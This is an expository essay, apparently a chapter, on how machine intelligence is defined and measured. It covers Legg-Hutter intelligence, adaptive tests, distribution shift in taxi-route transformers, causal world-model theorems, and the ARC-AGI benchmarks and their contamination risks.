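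Now let the sequences 000 and 111 count three times as much as each of the others. An agent that guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit it saw averages 61 per cent. One that also starts with 0 but then always guesses the opposite of the last bit averages 39 per cent. Learning from experience now helps because the weights favour environments in which the future resembles the past.

Some critics argue that the theorems make universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. This is correct, but it shows only that some unequal weighting is necessary, not that the weights should follow simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of measuring decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An employer choosing an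 agent for office work would also have little use for simplicity weights, since she wants weights that match how often each task comes up.

### The choice of reference machine

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to choose a computer on which to measure simplicity. A maze takes a few bits to specify on a machine with a built-in maze command and many more on one without it. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes an object's complexity by at most the length of the translator. This difference hardly matters for long strings, but it can greatly change the weights in $\Upsilon$, because ten extra bits divide a weight by 1,024.

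On another machine, the third of the three environments might need only 3 bits and the other two 10 each. The agent that succeeds in the first two would then earn 2/130 of the available score, so its result would fall from 99.4 to 1.5 per cent even though its behaviour hadn't changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can be taken arbitrarily far. They start from any policy that a program can carry out, such as standing still forever, and define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. On a suitable reference machine, that environment has a very short program and carries nearly all of the weight, so standing still is close to the best possible policy.

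The choice of reference machine can also give an excellent agent a very low score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weights all computable environments by simplicity and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can implement it, but it has the highest possible $\Upsilon$ when $\Upsilon$ is defined with the same reference machine that AIXI uses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound on machine intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses a different machine, and they call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

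Prediction is less vulnerable to a bad starting assumption, because a predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, so the assumption causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that wrongly believes a door leads to disaster never opens it, so it never discovers its mistake.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Legg and Hutter had already suggested allowing only very simple ones. They expected the choice among those to make little difference for highly capable agents, but acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant solution. An examiner can at least choose the machine before she sees the agent, since developers who choose it afterwards can give almost any agent a high score.

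### From a definition to a test

No one can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, even after choosing a reference machine. Finding a program that produces an object gives an upper limit on the object's complexity. Showing that no shorter program produces it requires knowing what every shorter program eventually outputs, and there is no general method for determining which of them will run forever.

Legg and Hutter therefore present their formula as a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Statisticians check a sequence for many kinds of regularity, but no finite set of checks can prove that it is random. If we *defined* randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. They think we should keep the strong definition and accept that tests only approximate it. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the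 infinite sum with a finite set of weighted tasks, which makes the measure practical but brings back the problem of choosing the tasks.

Legg and Hutter suggest estimating $\Upsilon$ by testing the agent on randomly generated environments. If an examiner could draw environments in proportion to their weights, the sample-size bounds for hidden tasks would apply. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that she would keep drawing the same few trivial ones, and that she would learn nothing from many environments because they give the same reward whatever the agent does.

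Their own *anytime test* makes three changes. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version of Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\text{length}(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p)\}$$

where $p$ ranges over the programs that produce $x$. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 30 bits. This quantity is computable, because a program that has already run too long to beat the best one found so far can be abandoned. The test also uses only environments in which the agent can always still influence its rewards. Finally, rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must expect a total of zero.

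The test then adapts to the agent:

1. It starts with a complexity level of 1 and a time limit of, say, a microsecond.
2. It picks an environment near the current level that the agent hasn't yet met.
3. It lets the agent act until the time runs out and records the average reward $R$.
4. It changes the level $\xi$ to $\xi + \xi R/2$ and makes the next time limit 50 per cent longer.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until someone stops it, and reports the average of all the recorded rewards.

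At level 8, for example, an average reward of 0.5 raises the level to 10, and −0.5 lowers it to 6. After about 35 environments, the time limit exceeds one second, so the test reaches a human pace fairly soon without assuming that the agent is human.

The test has several safeguards against agents that exploit the scoring. It never repeats an environment, so memorizing earlier ones doesn't help. An agent might try to stay among easy environments by failing slightly whenever the difficulty rises, but the difficulty falls only in proportion to its losses, and these count towards the final score. Another agent might act at random until it gets lucky and then stop, so the test ignores more of an agent's latest actions the longer it stays idle. If an agent took ten actions in the first fifth of the time and then stopped, only the first two would count.

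The final average may also fail to distinguish a strong agent from a random one, which averages zero. The level keeps rising as long as the agent earns positive rewards, so a strong agent may spend much of a long test near the limit of its ability, where it earns little. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect strong agents to stay above zero, because complex environments usually contain simple patterns that an intelligent agent can exploit, but they leave this unconfirmed.

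### People against a simple learner

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents*, gave a version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The two scored about the same, even though Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a journey and nobody considers it as intelligent as a person.

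The test probably did not measure most of what distinguishes people from Q-learning, because small artificial environments give people little opportunity to use language, knowledge of the world or experience of dealing with others. A test can avoid favouring any culture or species and still leave out the abilities we wanted to measure. A less plausible reading, open to someone committed to the definition, is that people are less generally intelligent than we think. Legg and Hutter had allowed for this possibility, since human brains are specialized for the information our senses provide.

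In *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), Hernández-Orallo reintroduces human knowledge by using a language model as the reference machine. The test asks for the continuation of a series such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A description such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" has low complexity, measured in bits, if the model assigns its wording a high probability after seeing the series and can carry it out in few steps. An item's difficulty is the complexity of its simplest adequate description. The test excludes a series if another rule of similar complexity would continue it differently.

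The examiner can produce new items on demand and calculate their difficulty from how she builds them, before any system has solved them. Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of these items to twelve language models. The models' success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79, so the measure captures something that makes these problems hard for current systems.

The test shares two limits with its predecessors. First, the reference-machine problem remains because another language model could rank the same items differently, although a model trained on human writing is a less arbitrary choice than most. Second, its items are series to continue, as in Hernández-Orallo's original *C-test* of the 1990s. He and Dowe acknowledged that the C-test had important limitations after a program by Dowe and Sanghi scored reasonably well on some IQ tests because it specialized in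 their typical questions.

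## What happens when the environment changes

A score on a random sample of mazes supports a claim only about the class of mazes sampled. But people often use a system in other environments. Someone may move a wall after the test, or a company may give a customer-service model new rules. This difference between the environments where a system is trained or tested and those where people use it is called a *distribution shift*.

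### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* how quickly performance can collapse after a shift. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each set of directions gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". The training data included no map. The models then had to produce complete routes between pairs of intersections that had not appeared together in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

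Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. They always left it a way to reach the destination in fewer than 100 turns.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
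| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged roughly 40 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of the rides would have included one. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

Even the model trained on random walks across the city succeeded only 51 per cent of the time at the highest detour level when the detours followed the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. This model was also larger than the shortest-route model and had far more training data. But size alone doesn't explain its advantage, because the performance of an equally large model trained on slightly varied shortest routes fell about as fast as the smaller model's.

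The first test used routes that were new to the models, and its result was accurate for rides without interruptions, but it provided no evidence about detours. In another of Vafa and colleagues' examples, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and a move is legal if the column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping track of the board. If games started with most columns full, it would often make illegal moves.

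### Measuring the loss

An agent's score can fall after the environment changes because the agent is making worse decisions or because the environment has become harder for every agent. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) separates these two causes by comparing each action with the best one available in the new environment. Its theory covers agents that learn from rewards.

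Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An action $a^\circ$ is *perfectly rational* if it maximizes $Q$ in the environment where people use the agent. The *rational value loss* of any other action is the reward it gives up:

$$\text{loss}(s,a) = Q(s,a^\circ) - Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a maze has two doors to the exit, and the agent has time to try only one. During training, the left door opens 90 per cent of the time and the right door 70 per cent, so an agent that learns to go left has no loss. After training, the left door rusts and opens only 50 per cent of the time. Going left now has a loss of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If both doors had rusted equally, the agent's success rate would have fallen just as far, but its loss would be zero because no other choice would have been better.

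Qian and colleagues add up the expected losses over all the steps of a task in the new environment, then do the same for training, averaging over the training episodes. The difference between the two totals is the *rational risk gap*, which is 0.2 in the example.

This measure is stricter than outcome rationality, because Qian and colleagues deliberately judge actions by their true value instead of the information the agent had. The gap therefore includes mistakes the agent couldn't have avoided, such as going left when it had no way of knowing the door had rusted.

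### Where the gap comes from

Qian and colleagues split the gap into an *extrinsic* part, caused by changes in the environment, and an *intrinsic* part, caused by limited generalization within the training environment. The gap caused by the rusted door is extrinsic. An intrinsic gap can arise when an agent's training episodes happen to lead mostly through easy junctions, so that its average loss in training is lower than its average loss at the junctions it would normally meet.

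They prove an upper limit for each part. For a task of $H$ steps, the extrinsic part is at most

$$L_s H\, W(p_0^\dagger, p_0) + L_s(L_p+1)\, H^2\, W(p^\dagger, p)$$

Here $p_0$ describes where the agent starts, $p$ describes how the environment responds to its actions, and the daggers mark the versions in use. $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. $L_s$ limits how sharply values can differ between neighbouring states, and $L_p$ limits how much a change in the environment's responses alters which states the agent visits. Doubling the length of a task quadruples the second term, because the changed responses can push the agent further off course at every step and the bound sums these effects over all steps.

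The intrinsic part has three terms. The first depends on how flexible the class of value functions is, measured by how well it can match random patterns of plus and minus signs on the visited states, because a very flexible class can fit accidents of the training episodes. The second shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of training episodes $T$ grows. In a 200-step task, it takes nearly 70,000 episodes to bring this term's contribution to the gap below a tenth of the largest possible loss at 95 per cent confidence. The third arises because the policy changes during training, and it doesn't shrink with more episodes. So the theory doesn't guarantee a gap of zero, even if the environment stays the same and training never ends.

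These are worst-case limits, so a large change can be harmless. If the left door had started to open every time, the distance between the two environments would have grown, but going left would still have been the correct choice.

### Taxi and Cliff Walking

Qian and colleagues tested their theory by training agents on two small standard games: picking up and dropping off a taxi passenger, and walking along a cliff without falling off. The games replaced 10 per cent of the agents' actions with random ones during training but not during evaluation.

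The theory suggests that limiting the flexibility of the network should reduce the gap. One way to do this is *L2 regularization*, which penalizes large weights in the network during training. These are the average gaps over five runs, with their spread:

| Strength of the penalty | Gap in Taxi | Gap in Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 ± 22.9 | 206.7 ± 26.5 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 15.1 ± 5.7 | 150.1 ± 18.1 |
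| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 17.2 ± 5.7 | 204.5 ± 24.5 |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 16.2 ± 5.6 | 162.7 ± 16.8 |

The strongest penalty worked best in both games. But in Cliff Walking a penalty of 10<sup>−4</sup> hardly helped, while one a thousand times weaker did help, so the gap doesn't fall steadily as the penalty increases. Qian and colleagues describe their experiments as in full agreement with their hypotheses. That seems too strong, given the uneven pattern and only five runs per setting.

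They also varied the share of random actions in training from 0 to 70 per cent, and the gap widened as training became less like the conditions of use. Varying the environment during training, a technique called *domain randomization*, reduced the gap in both games. The result for random actions doesn't isolate the effect of a changed environment, because an agent may also learn less when random actions replace most of its choices.

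Calculating the gap requires the true optimal values, which are rarely known outside small environments like these two. Qian and colleagues therefore offer a substitute that uses an algorithm's own estimates of $Q$. This increases the margin of error by at most $2H\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in those estimates, but $\varepsilon$ is also unknown without the true values. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate gets a perfect result of zero, however wrong the estimates are, so the substitute measures coherence rather than outcome rationality.

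### Working back from robustness to a causal model

Qian and colleagues put an upper limit on the loss that a change in the environment can cause. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, instead assume that an agent's losses stay small under many changes and work out what it must have learned.

A *causal model* specifies which variables in an environment directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. It can predict the effect of an *intervention*, an external change to the environment such as forcing a switch on. *Regret* is the difference between an agent's expected reward and that of the best possible policy.

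Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent acts optimally under a large enough set of interventions, an outsider can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's choices alone. If the agent has some regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

To illustrate the reconstruction, suppose a switch influences a lamp, and an agent that sees neither earns one point for correctly predicting whether the lamp is on. The examiner wants to find $q$, the probability that the lamp lights when someone forces the switch on.

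1. The examiner announces a number $r$. With probability $r$ she forces the switch on and leaves the lamp alone, and otherwise she forces the lamp off.
2. The lamp is now on with probability $rq$, so an optimal agent predicts "on" if $rq$ is more than one half.
3. She raises $r$ from 0 to 1 and notes where the agent's prediction changes.
4. The change happens at $r = 1/(2q)$. If it happens at 0.625, then $q = 0.8$.

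She can repeat this with the switch forced off. (If the lamp is then usually dark, she mixes in cases where she forces the lamp on.) If the two probabilities differ, the switch influences the lamp.

If the agent can have a regret of up to 0.05, it may change its prediction slightly too early or too late, at any $r$ between about 0.594 and 0.656, so the examiner's estimate of $q$ will be between 0.76 and 0.84. With larger regret, the reconstruction can miss weak causal links.

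The proof covers far more complicated environments, including variables that the agent never observes, but it relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis. Navigating a maze doesn't qualify. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, cite a 2025 extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to decisions that do.
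- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If the same answer were always right, the agent could succeed without knowing anything.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so whatever it must know here it must also know when nobody tells it.
- The agent handles interventions on *every* variable, and mixtures of them.

The result also has exceptions in finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the reward but never its average.

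Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to work out good policies after such interventions. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new drug can choose well without trial and error if she knows how the drug affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. By the theorem, she *must* know roughly this if she can do well after any such change.

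### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue many different goals in one fixed environment. Here the agent's actions affect the environment, as in a maze. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities that govern it must not change. The agent sees the current state in full and knows its goal.

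A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen, starting the dishwasher, and returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. Richens and colleagues describe an agent's competence by a maximum depth $n$ and a failure rate $\delta$. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

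Researchers recover the environment's probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, they could use such goals to find the unknown probability $P$ that a gate in a maze opens each time someone pushes it.

1. The examiner asks the agent to return to the gate and push it a fixed number of times, so that it opens *either* at most $r$ times *or* more than $r$ times.
2. The agent's actions show which of the two outcomes it is pursuing.
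3. She repeats this for each $r$ from zero up to the number of pushes.
4. At low values of $r$, "more than $r$" is the better choice. An optimal agent switches to "at most $r$" when $r$ reaches the median number of openings, which is close to $P$ times one more than the number of pushes.

If the gate opens 30 per cent of the time, the switch comes at 3 with nine pushes and at 30 with 99 pushes. The result with nine pushes determines $P$ only to within about 0.1, while the result with 99 determines it to within about 0.01.

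An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. If it chose an outcome with almost no chance of success when the other was nearly certain, it would violate its guaranteed success rate. The more often the agent pushes the gate, the closer the share of openings usually is to $P$, so the range in which it can switch narrows. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

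$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.3$, this gives the following largest possible errors, in percentage points:

| Goal depth | At least 90% of the best success rate | At least 50% | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.8 | 30.6 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

An agent that achieves very deep goals at only a tenth of the best possible rate must still encode more accurate probabilities than a reliable agent that can handle only short sequences. An agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve in its next step need not encode the probabilities at all, because it just has to know which action is most likely to work.

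In practice, the method may work under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

An agent "contains" a world model, in the theorem's sense, if someone who could question it about enough goals could calculate the environment's probabilities from its choices. The agent need not consult a model or plan with one. The proof applies however the agent works, so a huge table of the kind Block imagined would also contain a world model if it achieved the goals. We therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether such a table is intelligent.

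The two theorems also require an agent to know different things. Suppose two variables always change at the same moment. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment by knowing how likely each combination is, without knowing which variable influences the other. But if someone intervenes on one of them, the agent needs to know whether the other will change too. By this comparison, adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

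### When nobody announces the change

Both theorems describe agents that receive a goal or a description of the change. Yamin and colleagues study agents that know their goal but must learn from experience which environment they are in.

They prove that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that point. Suppose the agent always reaches a fork where taking the wrong branch loses it one point, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If its expected loss is at most 0.1 points in each environment, someone who read its memory at the fork could identify the environment at least 90 per cent of the time.

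Yamin and colleagues built a small world, ForkWorld, to illustrate this. A corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are secretly swapped. An agent that always presses the same button at the fork would succeed half the time.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last three steps | 88% |
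| Two versions with a learned memory of the whole episode | 75% and 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

The agent with no memory did worse than fixed guessing because it learned contradictory lessons from the two environments and often wavered at the fork until time ran out. The corridor gives no clue about the controls, so no agent could have known about them on its first visit to the fork. The agents with memory had to try an arm and come back.

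Good performance in hidden environments implies less about an agent's knowledge than the earlier theorems might suggest. The agent's memory must distinguish environments that call for different actions, but it doesn't need to contain a complete model of any of them. Yamin and colleagues show that an outsider could decode how the environment responds near the agent's current position only if the memory also contains enough information to predict the results of various one-step experiments. This must be assumed separately, because success doesn't guarantee it. In ForkWorld, the agent with the three-step memory succeeded most often among the agents with memory, but a less successful agent's memory was more useful for predicting the next position.

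### A guarantee that a test can't supply

If an examiner knew that an agent's regret would stay small after every possible intervention, she could extract a causal model from the agent's choices and use it to predict the effects of changes that nobody had tried. But Richens and Everitt assume this guarantee of small regret and don't explain how to obtain it.

The theorem requires low regret after every change. A finite test doesn't establish this, just as 100 solved mazes don't prove that an agent can solve the rest. An examiner who finds low regret on 50 changes can't apply the theorem unless she already knows that the agent will do well on all the others. Even with a random sample of changes, she would learn only about the agent's average regret.

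The proof of the theorem about goals needs only a limited number of either-or goals for each probability, so an examiner could in principle test all of them in a small environment. To determine the failure rate, however, she would have to compare the agent's success with the best possible, which she can calculate only if she already knows the probabilities that govern the environment. Even if she established that the agent was competent at these goals, it might stand still when given any other goal. Such an agent would be useless for almost everything, even though its choices would contain a complete model of the environment.

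The theorems are more useful for *refuting* a claim of robustness. Suppose the developers of the lamp-predicting agent say that its regret never exceeds 0.05, and the examiner knows that $q$ is 0.8. When $r$ is 0.9, the lamp is on with probability 0.72. If the agent still predicts "off", its regret is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, so that single choice disproves the claim.

### A second look at the Manhattan models

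Conversely, an agent's failures may not show that it has no model of its environment, although Vafa and colleagues drew that conclusion in 2024. Besides the detour results, they found that the models often treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. The street map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's output also contained streets with impossible directions that crossed over other streets. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

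Later work has revised this conclusion for the random-walk model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better on the taxi rides. It also restricts the test to rides that don't require longer planning than the training rides, since a failure to plan could otherwise be mistaken for a faulty map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal signals of the original random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could reliably read the taxi's position for 99.6 per cent of the intersections. When they edited the position signal to place the taxi elsewhere, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, so it was using the map.

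According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. The training rides started a median of 9 moves from their destination, while the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 moves away. The signal for the taxi's position becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. These conditions occur in 0.1 per cent of situations in training but 5.4 per cent in the longer rides. Detours cause the same problem by repeatedly sending the taxi away from its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout the ride, success in a demanding version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

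The original conclusion holds up better for the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues tested such a model and could reliably read the position for only 12.7 per cent of intersections. The model never succeeded in the detour test. Two models can therefore both fail after a detour even though one has a good map and the other has hardly any. The difference may not matter to a passenger, but it matters to a developer, because the first model needs more training in tracking its position on long rides, while the second still has to learn the street map.

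## Testing how well a system learns in unfamiliar environments

The two Manhattan models had trained on a great many taxi rides. The tests measured how well the models had learned the city, but not how much practice they had needed. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a test of intelligence should measure how much practice a system needs. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had.

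### Why skill alone is not enough

Chollet contrasts two definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described it in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The other definition, which Hernández-Orallo paraphrased from John McCarthy, is making machines do tasks they have neither seen nor been prepared for. A strong chess program meets Minsky's definition but is hardly any evidence of AI under McCarthy's.

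Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and she can probably use it to learn other things. But when a program plays chess well, its programmers may have done most of the learning. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of other tasks.

Developers can give a system a skill by building in knowledge or by supplying training data. According to Chollet, unlimited amounts of either let them produce any level of skill. An agent that has practised on millions of five-by-five mazes may have a real skill and deserve a certificate for that class of maze, but we can't tell from its score how much practice it would need on mazes with hexagonal cells.

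### The parts of the definition

Chollet makes the idea precise with Kolmogorov complexity. He takes the shortest program that solves a task to the required standard and treats its length as the amount there is to know. He then expresses three quantities as shares of that length:

- *Prior knowledge*, $P$, is the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to practise.
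- *Experience*, $E$, is the information about the solution that the system receives during practice. Data count only for what they add to the system's knowledge at that moment. Repeating a lesson that the system has absorbed adds nothing to $E$, but repeating one that it missed counts again.
- *Generalization difficulty*, $D$, is the share of the solution that is still missing from the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice tasks.

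In simplified form, the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks of

$$\frac{D}{P + E}$$

The full definition also weights tasks by their value and the level of skill required, and averages over the courses of practice a system could receive.

Generalization difficulty, $D$, explains why passing a memorized test doesn't count. If the test repeats the practice mazes, a program that solves the practice mazes also solves the test, so $D$ is zero. If an agent practises on three mazes and must then solve any maze, the shortest program for the practice mazes might just store three routes. Those routes are almost no help with other mazes, so $D$ is high. With thousands of practice mazes, a general search routine is shorter than a list of all the routes. The shortest program for the practice mazes is then close to one that solves any maze, so $D$ is low again.

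Suppose two agents get the same score on new mazes. The first starts with 10 per cent of the solution and learns another 10 per cent from one pass through the practice mazes, so its experience is 0.1 and its generalization difficulty is the remaining 0.8. Its result is 0.8/(0.1 + 0.1) = 4. The second starts with 60 per cent and needs nine passes to learn the same 10 per cent, so its experience is 0.9 and its generalization difficulty is 0.3. Its result is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.2. By this measure, the first agent is twenty times as intelligent as the second.

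### Can anyone measure this for a language model?

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. For language models, even estimating them is difficult in practice. A developer knows roughly how much text a model has trained on, but the definition requires knowing how much of that text was informative about a particular task. Outsiders usually can't see the text.

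It is also unclear when a language model's practice begins. If it begins with the first test question, all earlier training counts as prior knowledge, and $P$ can't exceed 1. If it begins with an untrained network, that training counts as experience, and $E$ has no upper limit, because a network that learns little from each example receives the same information many times. The same model could therefore look far less intelligent under the second definition, even though its behaviour is identical.

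Chollet designed his own test to control prior knowledge and experience instead of measuring them. It relies only on what psychologists call *core knowledge*, which people have from birth or early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist when they move. It gives every test taker the same few examples of each new task. If all test takers start with the same relevant knowledge, the examiner can compare their skill directly. But a language model may have had much more relevant practice than the examiner intended.

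### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published this test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids of up to 30 by 30 coloured cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that every shape slides to the nearest edge. The tasks differ from one another, and the official score comes from a private set, so storing solutions to the public tasks doesn't help.

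*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes later results. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each task before it answers. Language models that answered directly had done poorly throughout, but models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, did much better.

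ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, such as applying rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stands for. Longer chains of rules give a blind search more combinations to try. The tasks took people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. More than 400 untrained participants helped check that people could solve them.

In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry scored 24 per cent on the private tasks, at a computing cost of \$0.20 per task. The winners trained a small model on artificially generated puzzles and then used test-time training. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the commercial model of that name had scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on hidden tasks from ARC-AGI-2. The model didn't have to work within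 the competition's limits on computing, so the rise from 24 to 90 per cent doesn't measure eight months' progress.

### Learning the format

The private tasks in both versions resembled the public ones, which left an opening. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could use it:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions with a program.
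3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, if necessary for millions of puzzles.

After so much practice, the model may need little or no adaptation to solve a private puzzle it has never seen. The Foundation believes something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it.

Its evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. ARC tasks encode colours as numbers, and the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the Foundation's instructions contained neither the colour code nor the benchmark's name. The model had therefore almost certainly trained on ARC material. This is unsurprising because the public tasks had been on the web for years, and a few pages would have been enough to teach it the colours. The example doesn't show whether anyone trained the model on millions of similar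 puzzles, or how much its familiarity with ARC raised its score.

Hiding the tasks still prevented a model from memorizing them, and the private score could be an accurate estimate of performance on puzzles *of this kind*. But the puzzles were supposed to sample unfamiliar problems. If a model has practised the format, it has more experience than the examiner assumed and the puzzles' generalization difficulty is lower, and she can't tell from the score by how much. The Foundation concluded that private tasks must differ in kind from the public examples to test generalization.

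### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo command and a command that selects a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, then plan how to win.

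The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of recognizable things and conventions such as green for "go" from the games. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers also required that a million random moves in each game not beat any level after the easy first one.

To check that two games were different enough, the Foundation compared the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program could solve both games and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. This check puts the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity to practical use, because a short joint solution means that much of what a player learns in one game carries over to the other.

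Ten members of the public tried each candidate game in San Francisco, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. 486 people tested 414 candidates. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

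The games fall into three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Demonstrating the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The official competition |

The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking because the examiner has to send them to the model's provider. Both private sets are harder than the public one and mostly use different mechanics. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, so developers had much more to practise on.

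The Foundation never reports scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 of them by replaying human moves. The program is another table of stored routes, and it works because the games are deterministic, like the environments in Alexander's proof.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

A player earns points for finishing a level and loses them for wasting moves. Let $h$ be the number of actions in the human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level on their first attempt, and let $a$ be the number the machine used. The score for the level is

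$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people need 10 actions and a machine needs 100, the machine scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. Very efficient solutions can score slightly above 100 per cent, but a cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's average.

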